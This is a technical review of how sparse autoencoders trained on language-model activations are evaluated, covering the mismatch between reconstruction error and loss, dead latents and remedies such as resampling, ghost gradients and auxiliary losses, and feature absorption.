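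A more basic objection is that effective compute may be the wrong measure. An SAE that reduces a model's effective compute by 90% could still have latents that help a researcher find out what the model is doing, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted researchers to judge SAEs more by how useful they are for such work. Models with the same average loss also get the same compute figure, even if they have different weaknesses. A model trained on a tenth of the compute is probably worse at nearly everything hard, while a spliced model with the same loss might keep most of its abilities and fail on text for which its dictionary has no latents.

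## How reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions

Explained variance depends on the length of the SAE's error, $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, and ignores its direction. Loss recovered depends on both, because the later layers respond strongly to changes along some directions and hardly at all to changes along others. For a small error, the change in loss on one token is approximately

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

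where $g$ is the gradient, the vector that lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the activation. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $g$, the loss barely moves.

Suppose the activations at some layer have a variance of 95 along one direction and 5 along another, and the later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces only the first direction explains 95% of the variance but removes everything the later layers use. An SAE that reproduces only the second explains 5% and leaves the predictions unchanged. Real layers are less extreme, but training on MSE gives no extra weight to the directions that affect the model's predictions.

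### The equal-distance test

In 2024, Wes Gurnee measured how much the direction of the error matters, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. He ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, using Bloom's residual stream SAEs. For each token, he compared the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation:

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \epsilon\, u, \qquad \epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2$$

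Here $u$ is a random unit vector. The two points have the same squared error, so they also have the same explained variance. Gurnee spliced each into the model, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution shifted, so a few extreme tokens can't account for the gap. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

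Gurnee also tested two simple explanations. An L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short, so he rescaled the original activation to the reconstruction's length and spliced that in. The KL divergence was almost zero, which rules out length as the cause. Errors at neighbouring tokens might also add up if they all point in a consistent direction, so he replaced the activation of only one token in each passage. The KL divergence was still more than twice as high with the reconstruction as with the random point at that token.

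The gap varied a lot between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random points per token and found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as the typical random point, while many others did far more.

### Why random noise does less damage

Gurnee's first hypothesis was that the random points were an unfair comparison. Activations don't spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and the model may ignore some of them. If the model uses only $k$ of $d$ dimensions, then on average only a fraction $k/d$ of a random direction's squared length has any effect. If KL divergence grows with the squared length of the effective part, and the SAE's error lies entirely in the used dimensions, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use about 170 of the 768 dimensions, and a ratio of 2.2 about 350, neither of which seems absurd.

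A commenter on the post offered an explanation more favorable to SAEs. If a model stores many overlapping features, its later layers need to tolerate a little interference, perhaps by treating any small value as zero. Random noise spreads thinly over all the features and stays below the threshold. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets a few feature strengths wrong concentrates its error on those features, which can push their values across the threshold. Gurnee replied that if this were the explanation, nearly every reconstruction would give a bad result, but many gave ordinary ones.

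A third idea is that the SAE omits some features. Gurnee noted that the position vectors in GPT-2 small span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE could need 20 active latents just to represent a token's position. An L1 penalty discourages that, so the SAE may drop such dense features even though the model would predict better with a noisy version of every feature.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the first hypothesis with more realistic noise. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between two of them, and moved the original activation the same distance along that direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other tokens. Neither direction involves subtracting the original activation, which would partly erase it and do extra damage.

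Against these baselines, the gap mostly disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values caused nearly the same KL divergence as the realistic noise. Results at other layers varied considerably, which Lee and Heimersheim did not explain. The unfair baseline is therefore the best explanation for most of Gurnee's gap. But SAE errors still change the model's predictions about as much as pushing the activation along the difference between two unrelated tokens' activations. An SAE that kept what the model uses and discarded the rest should change the predictions less.

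The change in the model's predictions is also not proportional to the size of the error. When Lee and Heimersheim made the perturbations larger, the KL divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. Reducing the reconstruction error can therefore change the predictions a lot on one token and hardly at all on another, where the error was already within the flat region.

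### The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the error vectors themselves. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested on the rest. They asked how much of the error a matrix $B$ could predict from the original activation:

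$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The linear error $Bx$ is the part of the SAE's error that the regression predicts, and the nonlinear error is the remainder $r$. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. If an SAE leaves 20% of the activations' variance unexplained and the regression explains half of the error's variance, the linear and nonlinear errors each account for 10% of the activations' variance.

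In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size at a fixed L0 across several orders of magnitude of dictionary width. In the example, a wider SAE that lowers the unexplained share from 20% to 14% would do so by cutting the linear part from 10 points to 4, leaving the nonlinear part at 10. At the other layers tested, the nonlinear part may shrink a little as the dictionary grows, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

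Engels and colleagues interpret the linear part of the error as containing features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the linear part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small and come from a single starting SAE, so the interpretation is plausible but not established. The researchers also kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the active latents, which reduced the total share of variance left unexplained by only 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part.

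They then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and spliced the result into the model, using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Adding back a part reduced the language model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. So among similar SAEs at one layer, the size of the error is a fair guide to how much it raises the loss. It is a poor guide to how much an SAE can still be improved, because two SAEs with the same explained variance can differ greatly in the share of their error that a wider dictionary would remove.

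A small SAE's error on a token predicts much of a larger SAE's error on that token, so a dictionary with a better average score probably still reconstructs the same passages poorly.

### Training on the model's output

A researcher can also lower the spliced model's loss without reconstructing the activations better. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) removed the reconstruction term from the SAE's training loss in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their end-to-end SAE runs inside the language model during training and minimises the KL divergence between the spliced and intact predictions, plus an L1 penalty, while the language model's weights stay fixed. They trained these SAEs on GPT-2 small with 46,080 latents and compared them with ordinary SAEs, which they call local.

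End-to-end SAEs are clearly better than local SAEs by loss recovered. At the same L0, they raised the loss by less than 45% as much. At layer 6, a local SAE needed an L0 of 69.4 to keep the increase to about 0.145 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 27.5.

End-to-end SAEs have much higher reconstruction error than local SAEs, and the error persists in every layer after the SAE. The model with the SAE inserted therefore makes similar predictions to the original model through different internal states. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random initializations also learned quite different latents, whereas local SAEs learned similar ones. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the right output, so a low loss doesn't show that a dictionary matches the model's own features.

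Lee and Heimersheim found further signs that an end-to-end SAE's error points in a direction to which the model is insensitive. When they lengthened the error, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Moving activations along the end-to-end SAE's latent directions also changed the predictions less than moving them along a local SAE's. They had expected the opposite, because end-to-end latents are trained for their effect on the output.

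Braun and colleagues had anticipated the problem and trained a second version with an extra penalty on the reconstruction error at all later layers. It had an L0 of 36.8 and a loss increase of 0.125 nats. Its errors in the later layers were close to the local SAE's, and it learned similar latents from different starting points. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for a local SAE.

Most of the gain from end-to-end training may be possible with less compute. Karvonen (2025, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*) trained SAEs on MSE and added KL divergence to the training loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in the model's loss by 20 to 50%. For Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at $k$ of 40, 80 and 160, but not at 20. Other fixes, such as a small linear correction, gave part of the same gain, and combining them added little.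 Karvonen concludes that MSE training leaves a common error that is easy to correct. If so, a good part of the gap in loss between two SAEs may come from this error rather than from which latents they have learned.

### Changing the model and keeping the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE alone and fine-tuned the language model around it. They used low-rank adapters, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, so that the layer computes

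$$Wx + ABx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. The adapters minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE spliced in and the original model without it.

"Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders" reports results for Gemma 2 JumpReLU SAEs after fine-tuning only the layers that follow the SAE. The SAE receives the same activations as before, so its L0, MSE and explained variance can't change. Fine-tuning on 15 million tokens still closed 30 to 55% of the gap between the spliced and intact losses, with the largest percentage gains at low L0. If splicing originally raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, closing half of the gap would lower the spliced loss to 2.1. With a zero-ablated loss of 13, loss recovered would rise from 98.2% to 99.1% with the same SAE.

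Adapters on just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction. The loss improved overall but got worse on 37% of tokens. The activations after the SAE came slightly closer to the original model's, so the adapters did not make the model reach its predictions through different computations, as an end-to-end SAE does.

So loss recovered depends on both the SAE and the later layers that use its output. The same reconstruction can score badly with one set of later layers and well with another. Testing reconstructions with refitted predictors can also mislead, because information can survive in a form that the next layer can't use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs so that simple linear predictors, refitted to the reconstructions, work as well as they did on the original activations. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model's own frozen weights can use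 the reconstructions.

Chen and colleagues accept that a changed model is unsuitable for some applications. Anyone who wants to explain the original model has to decide whether an adapted one is still the same model. They argue that splicing in the SAE already changes the model, and that the adapters bring its predictions back towards the original's.

### The mismatch across layers, models and L0

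The effect of an SAE error can also depend on where it enters the model. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), the spliced loss is 15.7 bits with an early-layer SAE and 6.2 bits with a late one, compared with 5.3 bits for the intact model. The early figure is as bad as a uniform guess among about 54,000 tokens. Late SAEs might score better because they fit their layer better, or because fewer layers remain to amplify their errors. A single loss figure can't separate these two effects, so the paper proposes measuring the damage immediately after the SAE and again after each further layer.

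The single-author post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives a suggestive example of explained variance and loss diverging. All three SAEs below have $k = 8$ and are at a middle layer of a Pythia model.

| Model | Training tokens | Explained variance | Spliced loss divided by intact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 10 million | 80.7% | 1.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 10 million | 96.1% | 1.77 |
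| Pythia-70M | 50 million | 86.3% | 1.33 |

The larger model's SAE explains far more variance than the smaller model's, but it harms the model's predictions slightly more. The post attributes this to how explained variance is calculated, which involves dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations. The larger model's activations have about 18 times the variance, nearly all of it along one direction, while the squared error is only about 3.7 times larger. An SAE can therefore explain more than 90% of the variance by reconstructing that direction well and little else.

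The comparison between models is weak evidence, though, because the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap, each SAE comes from one training run, and 10 million tokens is very little training. At $k = 32$, the larger model did slightly worse after 10 million tokens and slightly better after 100 million. The third row is more informative because it compares two SAEs for the same model and layer. Five times the training raised explained variance by under 6 points but halved the extra loss.

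The share of the increase in loss that comes from the highest-variance direction differs between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with a version that handles this direction, the top principal component, separately and restores it before splicing. This reduced the increase in loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but by only 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight models.

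Splicing reconstructions into the model can even lower its loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a loss 0.20 nats lower with its reconstructions than with the original activations at $k = 64$. It describes the effect as previously unreported, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had seen loss recovered above 100% at one of Gemma-7B's attention outputs. A reconstruction that improves the predictions has changed the model's behaviour, so it can't be an exact copy of the activation.

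Reconstruction error may be a still weaker guide when researchers use latents to predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect, using six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B and three simple tasks, including copying and subject-verb agreement. Across 1,800 results per task, the correlation between FVU and the two prediction errors ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. Six SAEs at one site is a small sample, but the correlations should have been clearly positive if reconstruction error were a good guide here.

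## Dead latents and the window that defines them

A latent that never fires adds nothing to any reconstruction. If 10,000 of an SAE's 16,384 latents never fire, deleting them leaves L0, explained variance and loss recovered unchanged. None of those metrics measures how much of the dictionary is in use, so training loops log the fraction of dead latents separately.

### Counting how long a latent has been silent

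The program keeps a counter $c_i$ for each latent. After every batch, it resets the counters of the latents that fired to zero and adds the number of tokens in the batch to all the others. A latent is dead once its counter reaches a chosen window $W$:

$$\text{dead fraction} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge W]$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent can have a positive encoder output on every token and still be dead because that output is never among the k largest.

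If the counters start at zero, no latent can be dead until $W$ tokens have passed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) states this rule explicitly for its window of 10 million activations. With that window and batches of 4,096, a run shows 0% dead latents for about the first 2,400 steps, even if training is going badly.

There is no standard window. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe dead neurons (their word for latents) as those that have not fired in "a significant number of steps". Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* set the window at 2 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues later used 10 million. The older SAELens tutorial sets a window of 1,000 steps and a firing-frequency threshold of one in 10,000.

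The window varies even more in recent papers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses a window of 1,000 updates for JumpReLU SAEs and 100 for Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, counts dead latents across a million samples. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs on embeddings, where a retrieval model represents each text as a single vector, and calls a latent dead only if it never fires on the training corpus or the training queries.

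| Source | Rule | Window in tokens or samples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2024 | Silent for a number of tokens | 2 million |
| Gao and colleagues | Silent for a number of tokens | 10 million |
| SAELens, older tutorial | 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, with a frequency threshold of 0.0001 | 4.1 million |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, JumpReLU | 1,000 updates of 1,024 samples | 1 million |
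| The same paper, Matryoshka | 100 updates of 1,024 samples | 0.1 million |
| *SynthSAEBench* | Silent over an evaluation sample | 1 million |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Silent over all training texts and queries | The whole dataset |

The number of tokens covered by a window given in steps depends on the batch size. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, so their 10-million-token window lasted about 76 steps, while a 1,000-step window would have covered 131 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a window of 100 steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, and a reader has to convert both to tokens to compare them.

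A frequency threshold is a much stricter rule than a window. A latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens will fire about 205 times in the 4.1 million tokens of the SAELens window, so it counts as alive under the window rule. Under a threshold of one in 10,000, it would need about 410 firings, so it counts as dead. In the tutorial, these two settings would only have determined which latents to revive, and revival was switched off. The SAELens guide's current sample configuration sets neither.

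### The chance of missing a live latent

Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table gives this chance for several windows. The shortest, 8,192 tokens, is the sample Marks used to count live latents in Bloom's SAEs.

| Firing frequency | 8,192 tokens | 2 million | 4.1 million | 10 million |
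|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 44% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 82% | 66% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

A sample of 8,192 tokens is far too small to identify dead latents. The longer windows work well for latents that fire at least once in a million tokens, but they give different dead fractions when many latents fire less often. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 2,000 fire on average once in 10 million tokens and the rest fire often. A window of 4.1 million tokens flags about 1,330 of the rare latents as dead, or 8.1% of all latents. A window of 10 million flags about 740, or 4.5%. The set of flagged latents would change over time, and none of them is really dead.

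The formula also gives an upper bound on how often a silent latent is likely to fire. A latent that fires on more than about $3/N$ of tokens has less than a 5% chance of staying silent for $N$ tokens. After 10 million silent tokens, a researcher can be fairly confident that the latent fires less than about once in 3.3 million tokens, but can't conclude that it never fires.

The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. The firing frequencies of all $m$ latents add up to L0, so the average frequency is $L_0/m$. With an L0 of 64, that is about one in 256 tokens for 16,384 latents and one in 250,000 for 16 million. Frequencies also vary widely around the average. Gao and colleagues found that the log frequencies follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, whose peak moves towards rarer firing as the dictionary widens. Some of the rise in dead fraction with width could therefore come from a fixed window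 counting more rare latents as dead.

The formula overstates the chance of detecting a live latent because it treats tokens as independent. A latent for a narrow topic tends to fire many times in a passage on that topic and nowhere else. Suppose one fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens overall. In the SAELens window of 4.1 million tokens, which is only 16,000 passages of 256 tokens, it should fire about 41 times. If tokens were independent, it would almost certainly fire at least once. But if it fires in bursts of 20, the window will contain only about two suitable passages on average, and the chance of none is about $e^{-2}$, or 13%. Shuffling doesn't help much, because it scatters a passage's tokens over several batches that mostly fall inside the same window.

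The formula also assumes a fixed $p$, and during training each latent's firing frequency changes as its weights do.

### Why latents die

ReLU and TopK pass no gradient to the encoder weights of an inactive latent. Once a latent no longer fires on any of the training data, the reconstruction loss can't change its encoder, so only changes elsewhere in the SAE can bring it back.

The usual explanation for dead latents in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty is that the penalty pushes a latent to stop firing before it has found a useful direction. Anthropic gave this explanation in February 2024 for a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely in its very wide SAEs. Whenever such a latent fired, the gradient pushed it to fire less. Its weights on most of the model's neurons shrank towards zero, leaving weight mainly on neurons that were weakly active over the whole dataset.

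Training settings also affect how many latents die. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* found that a lower learning rate kills fewer latents, though its author stopped the runs early. Sparsity had a large effect in *Explanations that Transfer*, where an SAE with 9,216 latents had 29% dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$. A smaller $k$ lets fewer latents activate on each embedding, so more latents never make the top $k$.

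Some latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same configuration on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They trace the difference to a few entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on every input. At the start of training the SAE's offsets are zero, so the encoder output of latent $i$, with encoder weights $w_i$, splits into two parts:

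$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token, and the second varies with the input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets about +10 from it on every token and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

How common this is depends on the ratio

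$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents whose encoder output is negative on every one of $N$ tokens is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $C$ is roughly the largest value expected in $N$ draws from it, about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 8$ it gives 30%, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows, because about half of all random directions point away from the mean. The predicted share also depends on the number of tokens in the window. With 10 million tokens, $C$ rises to about 5.2 and the share at $\gamma = 8$ falls to 26%.

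TopK produces many more dead latents. When the constant part dominates, TopK selects the same $k$ of the $m$ latents on every token, and the dead share approaches $1 - k/m$, which is 99.2% for $k = 64$ and $m = 8{,}192$.

Simon and colleagues tested the ratio on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. Its rank correlation with the dead fraction at the start of training was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that lost the TopK competition. This is strong support for the formula, since no part of it was fitted to those data. The formula predicts slightly too many deaths on layers where extreme activations are more common than in a Gaussian, because a rare extreme token can make an otherwise silent latent fire.

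This cause probably matters less for SAEs trained on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But without their remedies, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. They normally start $b_{dec}$ at the geometric median of the activations, which removes most of the constant offset, so very wide dictionaries must lose latents for other reasons too.

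### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A latent reset this way should fire again almost immediately, since its encoder weights now match activations from the training data.

Resampling should therefore make the logged dead fraction drop suddenly and then creep up as some of the revived latents die again. The other curves jump too. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports resampling at steps 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each time, loss recovered rose sharply, while L0 shot up and soon settled only slightly above its old value. Giving dead latents fresh random weights was much worse, because L0 fell slightly but loss recovered fell a lot.

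A dead fraction logged shortly after a resample makes the run look better than it is. If the program also resets the counters, no revived latent can count as dead again until a full window has passed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* resamples every 2,500 updates but stops after the first 80% of training. Its runs last about 195,000 updates, so the final count comes about 39,000 updates after resampling stopped, which is long enough for latents that can't stay active without resampling to be counted as dead.

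### Ghost gradients

Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in January 2024 to give dead latents a continuous push instead of an occasional reset. At each step, the program adds a term to the loss:

1. It computes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ as usual.
2. It runs the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function. The exponential is positive everywhere and always has a slope, so even a latent with a negative encoder output receives a gradient.
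3. It scales the output of the dead latents to half the length of $e$.
4. It takes the squared distance between that output and $e$, rescales it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total.

The dead latents' output is always shorter than the error it is trained to match, so the gradient tends to push the latents' strengths up. The resulting SAEs had very few dead latents, and often none.

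Ghost gradients roughly double the compute for training an SAE. Anthropic argued that this was worthwhile because very large SAEs could easily have more than half of their latents dead even with resampling. An SAE of width $2m$ with half of its latents dead has as many live latents as an SAE of width $m$ with none dead, but takes twice the compute to train, so ghost gradients break even when about 50% of latents would otherwise be dead.

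Anthropic soon stopped using ghost gradients. In February, it disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so that all of them received ghost gradients. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also reported little difference on larger models. In March, it said that other changes to its training had superseded several earlier improvements, and the January and February posts now carry notes that its views on ghost gradients have changed. In a later post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic explained that it used neither resampling nor ghost gradients because less than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. By then it was also warming up the L1 coefficient, as the SAELens tutorial does.

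### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, is the version that most later papers adapt. It selects the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, reconstructs the error $e$ from them alone to get $\hat{e}$, and adds the result to the loss with a small weight:

$$L + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Typical settings are $k_{aux} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. The extra term adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses outputs the encoder has already computed. AuxK, combined with starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, removed nearly all dead latents from the GPT-2 SAEs. The number of dead latents rose early in training and then declined. In the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, 7% of them, more than a million, were still dead.

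How much an auxiliary loss reduces dead latents depends on the data. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut the average number from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$ and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 despite the loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Those latents still fired, but far less often than once per window, and the paper takes this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

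AuxK also gives no gradient to dead latents with negative outputs if the program applies ReLU to those outputs, because ReLU sets them to zero. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK did not revive latents that had started out permanently negative. It helped by stopping other latents from becoming negative while the SAE rearranged itself. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which trains SAEs on models that handle images and text, replaces ReLU in the auxiliary term with a leaky version that has a nonzero slope below zero. In a small synthetic test, this gave a gradient to latents that had received none. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids the problem by using the selected outputs in its auxiliary term even when they are negative.

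The auxiliary loss acts on the same latents that the counter flags, so the logged dead fraction is no longer an independent check. Gao and colleagues point out that a latent starts to receive the auxiliary gradient after 10 million tokens without firing, so one firing in 10 million tokens is roughly the lowest frequency at which a latent can settle. A latent that fires that rarely still resets its counter and lowers the dead fraction.

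### Preventing death at the start

Simon and colleagues propose starting $b_{dec}$ at the average activation or, better, the geometric median. This cut the dead fraction before training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein language model.

This partly contradicts Stevens's advice that subtracting the mean is unnecessary because the SAE can learn it. The SAE does learn the mean, but slowly when the offset is large. In synthetic experiments with $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias came within about 1% of the mean in 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50 to 70% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents were still dead.

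Centring fails to prevent dead latents when nearly all the variance lies along a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 58% of latents were dead after training even with centring. Rescaling the principal components to equal variance removed the remaining dead latents at initialisation.

A 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread instead uses a sample of data to set each encoder offset so that the latent fires on a share $10{,}000/m$ of tokens. With a million latents, each would initially fire on 1% of tokens, and about 10,000 would be active per token until the sparsity penalty reduced the number.

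### Live latents that are no use

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* shows that a low dead fraction can mislead. Neel Nanda trained SAEs on a one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these had nearly the same encoder direction. Anthropic reviewed his result and added that the latents' decoder directions looked random. The latents therefore fired on nearly the same tokens and added something close to noise to the reconstruction. A window of 4.1 million tokens would almost always count a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens as alive, and even 8,192 such latents would add less than 0.1 to L0. A histogram of firing frequencies shows the cluster of rarely firing latents.

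Latents that fire on every token also count as alive. When activations have a large constant offset, most of the latents that survive at the start are of this kind, so many of the survivors can be dense and reveal little about the input.

Few studies directly compare revived latents with latents that never died. Simon and colleagues come close with SAEs trained on a middle layer of ESM3. Without any remedy, about 75% of latents were dead. Normalising each activation and rescaling it reduced this to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer known biological concepts than the one with 75% dead latents.

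Centring the activations increased the number of biological concepts captured, out of 187, from 73 to 127 for an SAE with 8,192 latents. A centred SAE with only 2,048 latents captured 100. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from having fewer dead latents, since centring also changes what the live latents learn.

### Whether death does any harm

Some dead latents are arguably harmless. A researcher can prune them after training without changing any reconstruction. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which only 12 million of a dictionary's 34 million latents were alive, but that is still a dictionary of 12 million. On this view, the dead fraction measures wasted compute, and the right comparison is between SAEs with equal numbers of live latents. Anthropic compared ghost gradients with resampling this way and found that ghost gradients did as well or better.

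Simon and colleagues worry that when most of the dictionary is dead, each remaining latent has to cover several concepts, which would bring back the mixing that SAEs are supposed to undo. Gao and colleagues found substantially higher reconstruction error when many latents died. Both objections apply to an SAE that ends up smaller than its designer intended, but they are weaker for a dictionary that was deliberately made too wide and still has plenty of live latents.

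Any sparsity-fidelity curve should come with the number of live latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 60% of them dead, has only about 6,550 live ones, so comparing it with an SAE of the same nominal width and 5% dead latents is partly a comparison of dictionary sizes.

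## Sparse and accurate autoencoders that learn the wrong features

An SAE can have a low L0, a high explained variance and no dead latents, and still contain latents that match none of the language model's features. Sometimes the cause is a bad training run, but the training loss itself favours the wrong dictionary in at least two situations: when one feature implies another, and when the researcher sets L0 too low.

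### How absorption saves an active latent

Suppose a language model has one feature for "this word starts with S" and another for the word "short". The first is present whenever the second is. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs often learn a "short" latent that adds both directions to the reconstruction, and a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on that word, instead of one latent for each feature that both fire on "short". The paper calls this feature absorption.

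A two-feature example shows what the SAE gains. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the general feature and $f_2$ that of the specific one, at right angles and each of length one. The activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on a share $p_{11}$ of tokens, $f_1$ alone on a share $p_{10}$, and zero on the rest. The proof in the paper considers a family of SAEs in which $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

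| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (general) | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 (specific) | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only $f_1$ is present, latent 1 fires at strength 1 and latent 2 is silent. When both are present, latent 1 fires at $1-\delta$ and latent 2 at 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The L1 penalty applies to the average total strength, $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. L0 stays at $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ until $\delta$ reaches 1, when latent 1 stops firing on the shared tokens. L0 then drops by $p_{11}$, the firing frequency of the specific feature, to $p_{11} + p_{10}$. If the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while explained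 variance stays at 100%.

The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, but SAE training usually fixes decoder directions at length one. Under that constraint, latent 2 has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so full absorption cuts the total activation on a shared token from 2 to 1.41, rather than to 1. This weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. In a TopK SAE, L0 can't fall, but absorption frees a place for another latent, which raises explained variance.

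Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature but still learned the two unrelated features perfectly.

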